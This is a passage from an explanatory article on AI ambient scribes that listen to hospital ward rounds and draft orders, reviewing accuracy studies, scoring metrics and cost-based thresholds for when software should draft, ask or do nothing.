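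| Repeat the haemoglobin at six | Attending physician | Settled | 6 | Nothing |

Only the blood test is ready to become a new order, and someone still has to specify which six o'clock is meant. The cardiologist's entry is marked "opposed" rather than "withdrawn" because the cardiologist never took the advice back. That label keeps the software from recording that cardiology agreed. The pharmacist's query is still marked "raised", so tomorrow's restart has no dose yet.

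The "replaces" column matters most when the team returns to the subject. Suppose the nurse adds, "They've just moved his scope to Thursday," and the attending physician answers, "Then let's talk to gastro before we decide about restarting." A new entry to ask the gastroenterologist about restarting the drug replaces the entry to restart it tomorrow. The decision to hold the drug today and the blood test remain in place, because neither depended on the endoscopy being tomorrow. Without this column, the software would have two plans for the same drug and might pick whichever sounded more definite.

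For six short remarks, a strong language model would probably reach the same result by reading the transcript once at the end. The list is more useful on a long discussion, or when the team comes back to a patient from the corridor, and it shows the reviewing clinician exactly which turns to check. But if the software wrongly marks something "settled" at the second remark, it may interpret everything afterwards as if that were true, as the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment did. A second reading of the full transcript, by a model that hasn't seen the list, would catch some of these errors. Where the two results differ, the software can ask the doctor about that specific point (a later section covers when it should ask).

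### What the recording doesn't contain

A microphone can't record nods, so if the cardiologist nodded after "Not before the scope", the list would still mark the advice as opposed. This error is fairly harmless, but missing a glance can matter more. When an attending physician says "start heparin", they are teaching if they are looking at a student, but may want the drug given if they are looking at the resident. "Can you sort that out?" assigns a task to whoever the speaker is facing. A camera could pick up some of this, but it would also film patients in bed.

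The plan can also change after the recording stops. The cardiologist may call the attending physician later that morning, explain that this patient's stroke risk is unusually high, and persuade them to restart apixaban that evening at a lower dose. The list still shows "hold apixaban today" as settled, supported by three turns of transcript. If the resident then enters the new order by hand, the software should treat it as more recent than the round and not warn that it contradicts the plan. The record will show that the plan changed, but not why, unless somebody writes down the reason.

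Conditional decisions pose a different problem because the transcript contains all the words, but the facts the decision depends on don't exist yet. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) studies AI agents that make a decision and carry it out later. It recommends recording what each decision depends on and when it takes effect, passing on relevant news until the last moment when somebody could still change the decision, and then checking again. In its tests on artificial streams of events, decisions based on fresh information could still go out of date, and most of the remaining errors concerned timing.

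For the invented patient, the software would have to watch for the haemoglobin result and the endoscopy report. It would receive the haemoglobin as a number, but the attending physician said only "stable" and never specified how large a fall would be acceptable. Both stated conditions might also be met, with the endoscopy done on time and the morning's haemoglobin unchanged, yet restarting the drug could still be a bad idea if the endoscopy found an ulcer that was still bleeding. The method also works only for the links that the software recorded at the time, as *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* acknowledges. If the software missed the pharmacist's quiet "check the dose", it would have no link between the restart and the patient's kidney function, and a worse creatinine result the next morning would not delay the restart.

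## How accurately do current systems turn talk into plans and orders?

The closest test of an ambient scribe on ward rounds is *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026). Two language models, both now old, wrote the day's progress notes from transcripts of simulated rounds on five patients, and the better model got about 80% of the clinical details right. Most work on orders uses consultations between one doctor and one patient, where the best system in a 2025 competition scored 82 out of 100 for finding the right orders. Neither test separately counted how often the software turned a rejected proposal into an order.

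### Simulated rounds in intensive care

Clinicians based the simulated cases on real ones, and teams acted them out in a real intensive care unit. Several people spoke on each recording, and more than one team did rounds at the same time, so the audio had some of the noise of a working unit. But this noise could have had little effect on the results, because people checked the software's transcripts before the models received them. The study therefore measures how well a language model writes a note from a nearly clean transcript and doesn't test speech recognition.

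Verma and colleagues first used one case to improve their prompt, the instructions given to the model. They tried four versions and five models, though not in every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 57% to 74% by the third version, which required a separate list of orders and medications. It fell to 69% with the fourth, which may be chance variation on a single case. Another model's accuracy fell from 66% to 43% with the second version, although that version had helped Claude. A hospital that changes its model should therefore retest its prompt.

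They then ran the fourth version on five cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two physicians divided each transcript into small clinical elements, such as a blood result or a step in the plan, and added anything the models had made up. This gave roughly 100 elements per case. Three physicians judged how each model had handled each element.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
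|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Omitted | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Partly right | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Added without support in the transcript | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Average length of note | 535 words | 1,094 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all five cases. It omitted less than half as much as the older model but added three times as much, though with only five cases the extra additions could be due to chance. Its notes were also twice as long, and Verma and colleagues can't tell whether it understood the talk better or just wrote more of it down. This is a mixed result for a listening agent, because omissions from the plan can lead to missed orders and additions can lead to false ones.

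The published confidence interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 69.3% to 77.9%, contains an error because it excludes the model's average of 69.1%. The standard error in the same paper implies a range of about 60.3% to 77.9%, so the lower limit is probably a misprint. If so, the older model's true accuracy on cases like these could plausibly be anywhere in that wider range.

The physicians' judgements also leave some room for doubt. Their initial agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.58, and they settled their differences by discussion. They knew which model had written each note. Two of them had helped develop the prompt, using one of the five cases, which probably inflated the results a little.

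### Most of the errors were in the plan

Progress notes usually have four parts: Subjective (what the patient and staff report), Objective (examination and test results), Assessment (what the team thinks is going on) and Plan. Verma and colleagues give the errors in each part as a percentage of all the elements in a case.

| Part of the note | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
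| Subjective | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Objective | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Assessment | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Plan | 21.1% | 10.8% |

The Plan accounts for 68% of the older model's errors and 55% of the newer one's. These are shares of each model's total errors, not error rates for plans, and they may be high simply because the Plan contained the most elements. Still, a listening agent would draft orders from this part of the note.

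Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out "Repeat Basic Metabolic Panel at 2 PM", a timed blood test like the haemoglobin at six on the invented round. It also left out a decision to stop intravenous fluids in a patient who already had too much fluid. Both models omitted a nurse's concern about isolating a patient for flu.

In one case, the team planned to start hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, later that day, after confirming with the patient that they took it at home. Both models recorded the drug but left out the confirmation, which turned a conditional decision into an unconditional one. The physicians scored this error as partly right, but software that drafted orders from the note could prescribe a drug that the patient doesn't take.

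The additions were mostly plausible things that nobody had discussed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote "No transfusion indicated at present, given stability" for a patient whose team hadn't mentioned transfusion. It also wrote that the team would clarify the patient's code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation), which hadn't come up either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a plan for continued monitoring in intensive care. Verma and colleagues trace some of the additions to their template, which had headings for most organ systems to reduce omissions. The models sometimes wrote a plan under a heading for a system the team hadn't discussed.

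None of these additions would lead directly to a drug order, but the transfusion line could still mislead a night doctor, who would reasonably think the day team had considered a transfusion and decided against it.

None of the published examples shows a model recording a rejected proposal as the plan, but this is weak evidence that models avoid the error, because the study's categories have no obvious place for it. Verma and colleagues define an addition as something absent from the transcript, and a rejected proposal is in the transcript. If a model had written "restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily" after the invented round, one physician might have called it an addition and another might have called it partly right. Either way, readers couldn't have identified the error from the totals. The simulated teams also ended by listing the day's new and discontinued orders (a later section covers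 this practice), which probably made the settled plan easier to find.

The physicians separately rated how much harm each error could do. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average case had 6.6 errors with no potential for harm, 25.2 with low potential and 0.2 with moderate potential, or one moderate error in the whole study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 5.0, 15.2 and none. These ratings are encouraging, but they apply to errors in a note, and the missing confirmation matters more if the software has already drafted the order. Someone checking nine notes like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would also have about 180 errors to find, nearly all minor.

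People also make errors when they communicate on rounds. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which staff inaccurately communicated 38.9% of the laboratory data on intensive care rounds, mostly by leaving things out, and the team noticed only 7.8% of these errors. They warn against comparing such figures with their 80%, because nobody tested the two side by side. The earlier study also shows a limit of scoring a note against the transcript, since a scribe that accurately recorded a wrong potassium value read out by the resident would be scored as correct.

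The models sometimes recovered the right information from context when the transcript was wrong. Verma and colleagues see this as potentially useful in a noisy unit but also as a safety risk, because the models didn't flag the changes. An unflagged correction to a drug name may be right most of the time but disastrous when it is wrong, and the reviewing doctor has no reason to check it.

Anthropic has replaced both models several times, so current ones may well do much better. A single upgrade halved the errors in the Plan, but it also came with more additions, so some types of error may not fall as models improve.

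### Orders from consultations with one doctor

Researchers at Microsoft have tested the extraction of orders more directly. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset, SIMORD ("simulated orders"). The conversations come from two public collections, one of doctor–patient conversations curated by medical experts and one of mock primary care consultations. Annotators with medical training listed the orders in each conversation as a doctor would enter them after the visit, including drugs, laboratory tests, imaging and follow-up appointments. For each order, they recorded a description, the type, the reason (if the doctor gave one) and the provenance. The annotators' agreement was 0.768.

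Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) describe a competition based on the dataset in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*. The final ranking includes six teams. The match score is the F1 for finding the real orders, and the provenance score is the F1 for the turn numbers the system cited. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Team | Language model | Match | Provenance |
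|---|---|---|---|
| WangLab | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 63.0 |
| silver_shaw | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| MISo KeaneBeanz | Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | 48.4 |
| EXL Health AI Lab | MedGemma 27B | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| MasonNLP | Llama 4 17B | 55.5 | 41.3 |
| HerTrials | Llama 3.2 3.2B | 31.2 | 5.6 |
| Organisers' baseline, not ranked | GPT-4o | 63.6 | 1.0 |

The organisers gave GPT-4o a simple prompt with one example. WangLab gave GPT-4 detailed rules for every field and restricted its output to a fixed format. The difference between provenance scores of 1.0 and 63.0 suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how developers prompt the model.

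Even a score of 63.0 would be a problem for a clinician who relies on the cited turns to check an order. In a typical example from *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025* (Karim and Uzuner, 2025), the system cited turn 100 for a blood test but missed turn 98, which was also part of the evidence. On the invented round, a system that cited only "Hold today" would point the doctor to a remark that doesn't name the drug.

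Karim and Uzuner also found that their system invented an order for an email follow-up in one month when the doctor had ordered only drugs. In another case, it mistook "two to three weeks", the timing of a blood test, for a follow-up visit. It sometimes split one order into several. In the earlier Microsoft tests, Corbeil and colleagues found that models merged several blood tests that the doctor had listed in one turn. The scoring counted the merged tests as missed.

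More elaborate methods did worse than a single worked example in *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-OE 2025* (Balachandran, Durgapraveen and colleagues, 2025), which compared three ways of using MedGemma, a medical language model from Google. The first gave the model one worked example, the second had it reason in repeated steps, and the third divided the work among four simulated agents that found, paired, formatted and checked the orders. The smaller version of the model averaged 0.436 across the scored fields with the single example, 0.277 with repeated reasoning and 0.111 with the four agents. The larger version averaged 0.549 with the example and 0.370 with repeated reasoning.

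Balachandran and colleagues think that the extra steps introduced errors, such as made-up links between remarks. Building a running list of proposals also takes several steps, so it could have the same problem. They used fairly small models on clean transcripts, though, and suggest that explicit reasoning might help more when the talk is messy.

### Why these consultations can't test disagreement

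The competition's transcripts label every turn as either doctor or patient. Under this scheme, the resident, cardiologist and attending physician in the apixaban exchange would all be "doctor", and the pharmacist and nurse would have no suitable label.

When only one doctor is speaking, the doctor's latest statement about a drug is usually the plan, unless the patient refuses. The conversations include revisions, so they test whether software can follow a change of mind, but not whether it can recognize that one doctor has overruled another or that a consulting specialist was only giving advice.

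The wording is also easier to interpret, because most of the reasoning is over by the time a doctor tells the patient the plan. In the organisers' example, the doctor says "i want to put you on some lasix", followed by the dose, and the correct output is an order for Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid. On a ward round, the cardiologist's "I'd restart it, five twice a day" has almost the same form. A system tuned to treat such sentences as orders could do very well on these consultations, but it would also draft an order for apixaban for the invented patient.

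The task doesn't require models to tell discussion from orders either. Corbeil and colleagues prompt the model to document the orders the doctor is placing, but include no field for who decided, whether anyone objected or what has to happen first. Balachandran and colleagues found that annotators weren't always consistent about what counted as a valid order, even with a single doctor. Agreement would probably be lower for a team, where annotators would also have to judge whether the attending physician was giving an order or still thinking aloud.

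### Does "continue" need an order?

In another part of the organisers' example, the doctor says of an acid reflux drug, "let's continue with omeprazole, 20 milligrams a day". The correct output is no order, because the rules exclude drugs that the patient already has unless the doctor explicitly renews them. In Verma and colleagues' study, by contrast, the physicians counted it as an omission when both Claude models' plans left out "Continue oxycodone 5-10 q4h", an instruction to keep giving an opioid painkiller every four hours.

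Both rules make sense for their purpose. A progress note should show that the team reviewed the painkiller and chose to keep it. A new order for a drug the patient is already receiving could lead a nurse to give it twice. But the same output could be right under one scheme and wrong under the other, so the 80% and the 81.8 measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

Whether "continue" needs an order on a ward depends on what is already in the record. If the patient has an active hospital order for oxycodone, nobody needs to do anything. If the patient took it at home and nobody has ordered it since admission, someone has to write a new order. If the current order expires tonight, someone has to renew it. The doctor could say the same sentence in all three situations, so in a fair test the software has to receive the list of active orders along with the transcript.

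### What the match score hides

F1 combines two types of error in one number, so very different systems can get the same score. Suppose a team makes four decisions that need orders.

| | System that finds two and invents none | System that finds all four and invents four |
|---|---|---|
| Real orders found | 2 | 4 |
| Missed orders | 2 | 0 |
| False orders | 0 | 4 |
| Precision | 2/2 = 1.00 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
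| Recall | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The cautious system's drafts are all correct, but it misses two orders, which the resident has to remember without help. The other system misses nothing, but half of its drafts are wrong. The F1 score doesn't help a hospital choose between them, because the better choice depends on how carefully its doctors check drafts and how dangerous the false orders are.

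The MasonNLP results may be a real case of this. Karim and Uzuner report that 20 of their system's orders on the 100 test consultations, or 4.7%, lacked a description, which implies about 425 orders in total. The annotators found 255 in the 100 consultations that teams used for development. If the test consultations contained about as many, a match score of 55.5 would mean that the system found a bit over 70% of the real orders, but that more than half of the orders it listed matched no real order. Some of the extra orders would come from the system splitting single orders. These estimates are rough, but they show what a doctor would have to deal with much more clearly than the score does.

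On the invented round, the only new order needed is the repeat haemoglobin. A system that drafts both this test and apixaban has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which again gives an F1 of 0.67. A system that drafts nothing scores 0. The first system should clearly score lower than the second, because apixaban is a blood thinner and the patient has had a recent bleed.

The competition's scoring could also miss a reversed decision, because it pairs a system's order with a real one by the words their descriptions share. "Restart apixaban today" and "hold apixaban today" share two of their three words, so the scoring could treat them as the same order. The separate score for descriptions, which also counts shared words, would then give the wrong order 0.67. This matters less in the competition, because its consultations mostly concern new drugs and tests. Teams on ward rounds constantly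 hold, stop and restart drugs, so scoring for rounds should check the action first.

### What a test for ward rounds should count

A useful test would report at least four errors separately. Nobody in the studies above measured them this way for a team of clinicians.

| Error | How to calculate it | Example from the invented round |
|---|---|---|
| False order from a rejected proposal | Rejected proposals that became orders, divided by all rejected proposals | A draft order for apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
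| Missed order | Settled decisions that needed an order but got none, divided by all that needed one | No order for the haemoglobin |
| Wrong speaker | Decisive remarks attributed to the wrong person or role, divided by all decisive remarks | "Hold today" attributed to the resident |
| Wrong status | Courses of action given the wrong status, divided by all that the team discussed | Tomorrow's restart listed as settled, with no conditions |

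The error rate for false orders depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose that software drafts 500 orders in a month and three of them come from proposals the teams rejected. That is 0.6% of all drafts, which seems negligible. But if the teams rejected only 60 proposals that month, the software drafted orders for 5% of them. The second figure is a better measure of whether the software can tell discussion from decision. It also prevents a vendor from getting a perfect score on recordings where nobody disagreed.

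The test should count invented orders, such as the email follow-up, separately because they have a different cause. An invented order has no basis in the talk, so checking the cited turns should expose it. A false order from a rejected proposal comes with a real quotation from a doctor, which a hurried reviewer could easily take as confirmation.

Running each case twice, once with the raw audio and once with a human-corrected transcript, would also help show where errors arise. If the software drafts an apixaban order only from the raw audio, the likely cause is a lost "Not" or a wrong speaker label, and a better microphone might fix it. If it makes the same mistake with the corrected transcript, the language model misread the discussion. Verma and colleagues' study could detect only the second problem.

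Finally, the people who write the answer key should record where they couldn't agree. Some remarks will be ambiguous even to experienced clinicians, and a system shouldn't lose marks for leaving those open (the next section covers when it should ask for clarification).

### Scribes on real wards

Hospitals have started to use AI scribes on real ward rounds, but they have mostly measured time. Qamar, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report on an ear, nose and throat department in Oxford in *Improving ward round documentation using the Heidi Health application*. For four days, the residents wrote their notes after the round as usual. For another four, a scribe called Heidi transcribed the discussions with patients and filled in a template. The median time per note fell from 5 minutes (41 notes) to just over 2 minutes (33 notes) with Heidi. Each note was timed from when the doctor created the document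 to when they saved it, so the time included checking the text.

This is a large saving for the residents, and it comes from real rounds. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Qamar and colleagues write that they found no inaccuracies or invented content in any note, but they don't say how anyone checked. They also conclude that the scribe improved accuracy, without giving an error rate for the handwritten or typed notes it replaced. Even a perfect check of all 33 notes that found no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9% of notes.

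By contrast, the physicians who checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes line by line found about 20 errors in each. Intensive care notes are longer and more complicated than those on a surgical ward, and many of the errors were trivial. Even so, the gap between 20 and none is so wide that the two groups were probably looking for different things. A resident checking a note in two minutes will notice a wrong operation but may overlook a missing condition.

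*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) describes a larger hospital study, published in September 2026, that compared documentation before and after several hospital sites introduced a scribe for staff from several professions. The researchers assessed documentation time, note quality and the experience of clinicians and patients, and concluded that the scribe reduced the documentation burden. The study covered encounters between clinicians and patients, so its findings on note quality don't establish how a scribe handles a team that is arguing about treatment.

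The same is true of a much bigger British trial. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* describes more than 17,000 encounters at nine sites, including hospitals, general practices and mental health services. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients when they used the TORTUS scribe. Great Ormond Street Hospital, which led the trial, then planned to introduce it in its outpatient clinics.

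Direct observation in simpler settings shows smaller gains. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, in which outside observers timed the consultations, found that a scribe saved 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation. The notes also contained more plans than before. The scribe may have captured plans that doctors used to leave out, or it may have recorded as plans some things they had only mentioned. The summaries weren't always accurate, and the doctors had to review every one.

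Reviews also find that studies measure time more often than accuracy. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies and found six that measured how scribes performed in real use. These six rarely examined transcription errors or fabricated content. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a University of Edinburgh review, based on a March 2026 search, found 27 articles on introducing scribes, 13 of them empirical studies.

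Clinicians in intensive care seem to expect more than this evidence can support. In the interview study *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one attending physician predicted "more thorough documentation of the things that we talk about on rounds". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer notes arguably provided that. But a more thorough note is also more likely to include proposals the team rejected, and it has to identify them as rejected.

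Future results from wards will also depend on which conversations clinicians choose to record. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians used a scribe in only 18.2% of 10,344 encounters, and those patients were somewhat younger than the rest. On a ward, doctors may well switch the software off for a complicated patient with three specialties at the bedside, because they expect a poor note. A hospital that measures accuracy only on its recordings would then leave out the discussions most likely to produce a false order.

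## When should the system draft an order, ask a question or do nothing?

A listening agent will often be unable to tell for certain whether the team decided on an order. It can draft the order anyway, ask somebody, or leave the matter to the clinicians. The best choice depends on how likely the team is to have decided on the order and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### A small model of the choice

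This model is an illustration with invented numbers. The software estimates p, the probability that the team settled the order, from the conversation. F is the cost of a false draft, M the cost of a missed order and Q the cost of asking, each combining harm to the patient with clinicians' time. An action's expected cost is its average cost over many similar cases. The last three columns use F = 10, M = 5 and Q = 1.

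| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the order | (1 − p)F | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | pM | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Ask | Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the team had settled the order, F the penalty for drafting an order it hadn't settled, and M the penalty for missing one it had. The expected penalty is (1 − p)F for drafting and pM for doing nothing. If the software can't ask, drafting is therefore better when p exceeds F/(F + M). With F = 10 and M = 5, that threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67.

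If the software can ask a question, which carries a penalty of 1, doing nothing has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 0.2, because 5p is then less than 1. Drafting has the lowest when p is above 0.9, because 10(1 − p) is then less than 1. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the software should ask. Drafting and doing nothing are equally good when p is about 0.67, where each has an expected penalty of 3.33. If the penalty for a question were higher than that, asking would never be worthwhile.

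Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same idea to LookOut, a Microsoft program from the 1990s that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on how likely the user was to want help.

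The model assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the team had settled 90% of the orders to which the software gives a probability of 0.9. It also assumes that the person asked gives a correct answer. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested what happens when this second assumption fails, using programs that computed risk scores from 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and asked a simulated clinician about missing facts. When the clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions and got 5% wrong, every method that relied on asking lost 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the loss came from "don't know" answers to the one question that mattered.

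### Why a blood test and a blood thinner need different thresholds

The costs differ so much between orders that one threshold can't suit them all. The next table applies the model to three orders, again with invented costs and Q = 1.

| Order | F | M | Do nothing | Ask | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat haemoglobin | 2 | 20 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Restart apixaban before the endoscopy | 100 | 10 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
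| Refer to physiotherapy | 1 | 2 | Below 0.33 | Never | Above 0.33 |

A missed haemoglobin test could leave a new bleed unnoticed, whereas a false draft takes a moment to delete or, at worst, leads to a needless blood sample. The software should therefore draft the test even if it is only slightly more likely than not that the team wanted it. A false apixaban draft could restart the bleeding if somebody signs it, so the software should draft that order only if the team almost certainly wanted it. A mistake about the referral would do so little harm either way that asking would be more trouble than the mistake.

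A wrong answer also does more harm when the drug is dangerous. If one answer in twenty is wrong, the threshold below which the software should do nothing about apixaban rises from 0.1 to about 0.41, because each question has a small chance of getting a mistaken "yes". The software should therefore ask someone who knows the answer.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent does better when it takes the stakes into account. The agent played a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient's disease earned 10. One version estimated how much each question would improve its final answer, and asked only if the gain exceeded the penalty for asking. When that penalty was low, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best version that used a single confidence threshold. The researchers chose the point values, and a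 hospital would have to assign values to its orders in the same way. It seems better for clinicians and pharmacists to debate those values openly than for a vendor to set them out of sight.

### Can the software's confidence be trusted?

Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the software is 95% confident that the team has settled each of a group of orders, but the team has settled only 80% of them. Using the values in the first table, the software would draft these orders, even though the true expected cost is 2 for each draft and 1 for a question.

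The available measurements of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy come mostly from written text, and they vary a lot. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had language models extract facts from 1,000 drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the labels, but both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident on the X-ray reports, with calibration errors of 0.147 and 0.085.

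Both models did far worse on findings that the radiologist had hedged with phrases such as "cannot exclude". Their calibration errors on these findings were 0.525 and 0.396, and only 31% and 44% of their extractions were correct. No confidence threshold could keep the share of wrong extractions below 10%, so the method sent every hedged finding to a person. *RadAnnotate* (2026) reached the same result on radiology reports and also sent every report with an uncertain finding to manual review.

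This is a problem for a listening agent, since "let's maybe get a CT" is also a hedge. The comparison is loose, because a radiologist hedges about what is true, while an attending physician may hedge out of politeness about something already decided. Even so, calibration is probably no better for spoken hedges.

Speech also seems to lower confidence scores in general. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), a paper on insurance claims, reports typical scores of 0.85 to 0.95 for formal medical letters but 0.65 to 0.80 for informal phone transcripts and claimants' first statements. If ward talk scored like the phone calls, an agent that drafted orders only at 0.9 or above would ask about nearly everything.

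A hospital that relies on confidence thresholds would probably do better with a better-calibrated model than with a slightly more accurate one. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), one model was right 95.7% of the time with a calibration error of 0.123, while another was right 95.0% of the time with a calibration error of 0.039.

Developers can correct a model's confidence if they have labelled examples. Vera Zúñiga did this with 30% of the synthetic cases and reduced the calibration error to 0.002 for both models. Those cases all came from the same generator, which made the correction easy. A ward would need labelled decisions from its own rounds, including the arguments, and would have to repeat the work whenever the vendor changed the model.

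It could also replace the model's confidence with a record of what clinicians did in similar cases. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) simulated this for software that sorts patients' treatment histories into successive lines of therapy. To reduce the remaining errors to 5%, physicians had to review 28% fewer cases than when cases were selected using the model's self-reported confidence. For orders, the record would show which drafts clinicians signed, changed or deleted. It would be useful only if clinicians notice the wrong drafts, which the next section discusses.

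### A test of automated questions to clinicians

Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, built a system that asks clinicians about gaps in what it heard. Their method is called Draft, Ask, Update. A language model drafts a note, a set of diagnosis codes or a list of orders from the transcript. It then decides whether to ask a question of up to 20 words. If it asks, it uses the reply, which can be up to five words, to update the draft. It can repeat this up to five times.

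An audit of 3,000 real primary care visits in the United States compared notes drafted by a language model with facts from the clinicians' own notes to find what the drafts lacked. About 33% of the missing facts, such as doses and past history, were only in the patient's record. Another 32% were examination findings and vital signs that nobody had said aloud. The drafting model had simply left out 15%, and the speakers had only implied 11%. Misheard words caused less than 1%.

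Cohen and colleagues estimate that short questions to the clinician could recover about 47% of the missing facts. Most of the rest required checking the record or reading the transcript more carefully, neither of which takes up a clinician's time. A language model classified why each fact was missing and no person relabelled the results, so these proportions are approximate.

They tested orders separately, on the 100 test consultations from the 2025 competition. They also damaged the transcripts in five ways to see which damage could be repaired by asking questions. Results are given as the competition's match score, out of 100.

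| Transcript | No questions | Up to five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Medical terms misheard | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Some turns removed | 51.7 | 65.9 |
| Details replaced by phrases like "same as last time" | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Medical terms replaced by everyday words | 52.9 | 65.2 |
| Physical details replaced by phrases like "this side" | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Asking questions helped a great deal when the transcript had lost the content of an order, but not at all when the transcript was intact. WangLab's competition entry did better on the intact transcripts without asking any questions, so a team with good recordings may gain more from improving extraction than from asking questions.

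Even the large gains are upper limits, because a language model played the clinician and could see the original transcript and the list of correct orders. A resident with eight more patients to see may forget, guess or ignore the question. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they didn't measure how much time the questions would take or how much they would irritate clinicians. They therefore measured the benefit of asking but not Q in the model above.

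The order questions also address a different problem from the one on a ward round. Under its instructions, the model looks for missing or vague orders and never checks whether anyone decided on them. A drug order counts as adequate once it has a name, a dose and a frequency or route, so the cardiologist's rejected apixaban, 5 mg twice daily, would pass. A laboratory order needs only the name of the test, so the system would also accept "repeat haemoglobin" without checking which six o'clock the attending physician meant.

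About 9% of the 21,309 question turns on the real visits, which covered notes and diagnosis codes but not orders, left the draft worse. In 39% of these harmful turns, the model asked about something that the draft or transcript had already settled. In 23%, it asked for detail that nobody had documented. The model also mishandled some replies. In 40% of the harmful turns, the simulated clinician had nothing to add, but the model rewrote the draft anyway and damaged correct text.

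Cohen and colleagues conclude that the system should leave the draft unchanged after an empty answer and shouldn't reopen settled facts. Both rules would suit a ward round. Once the attending physician has said "Hold today", asking whether to restart apixaban only creates a risk that someone will select the wrong answer.

### "At six" as a question worth asking

On the invented round, the software can be nearly certain that the attending physician wants another haemoglobin test, so it should draft the order. Only the time is unclear, so it should ask, "Six this evening or six tomorrow morning?" The question takes a few seconds to answer, but if the software guesses tomorrow morning and the physician meant this evening, a new bleed could go unnoticed for twelve hours.

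The software should check the record before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either search for an answer or ask a busy person. The higher the penalty for asking, the more failed searches the agent should accept first. It should ask at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failures when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. Here, one search might be enough. If the ward takes blood at six every morning and this patient is already on the list, the attending physician probably meant an extra test this evening, and the software can offer that as the more likely option.

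The system could ask its question in the draft order instead of aloud, by leaving the time blank and offering the resident two choices before they sign. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. But this works only if the resident knows the answer. If not, a spoken question at the bedside is better than a blank field two hours later.

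The pharmacist's query about the dose also needs an answer, but not during the round. Nobody can restart apixaban before tomorrow, so the software can send the question to the pharmacist and keep the restart on hold until the reply comes. Vera Zúñiga's results support this restraint. A program that asked only about facts that could change the result was as accurate (99.4%) as one that asked about every missing fact, with about half as many questions.

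The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Restart apixaban 5 mg?" with a large "Yes" button makes it easy for a hurried doctor to agree. "Apixaban today: hold or restart?" makes both answers equally easy to give and doesn't present the rejected proposal as the plan.

### When to ask, and whom

Most questions asked in the middle of a discussion come too early. After the cardiologist's remark, the software might ask whether to restart apixaban when the attending physician is about to answer that anyway. Rounds are also interrupted often already. In *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units*, 46% of respondents said that rounds were usually or always interrupted, most often by pages and phone calls. *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, another survey of intensive care, reports an average of 4.3 minutes per patient. Two ten-second questions would take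 up 8% of that time.

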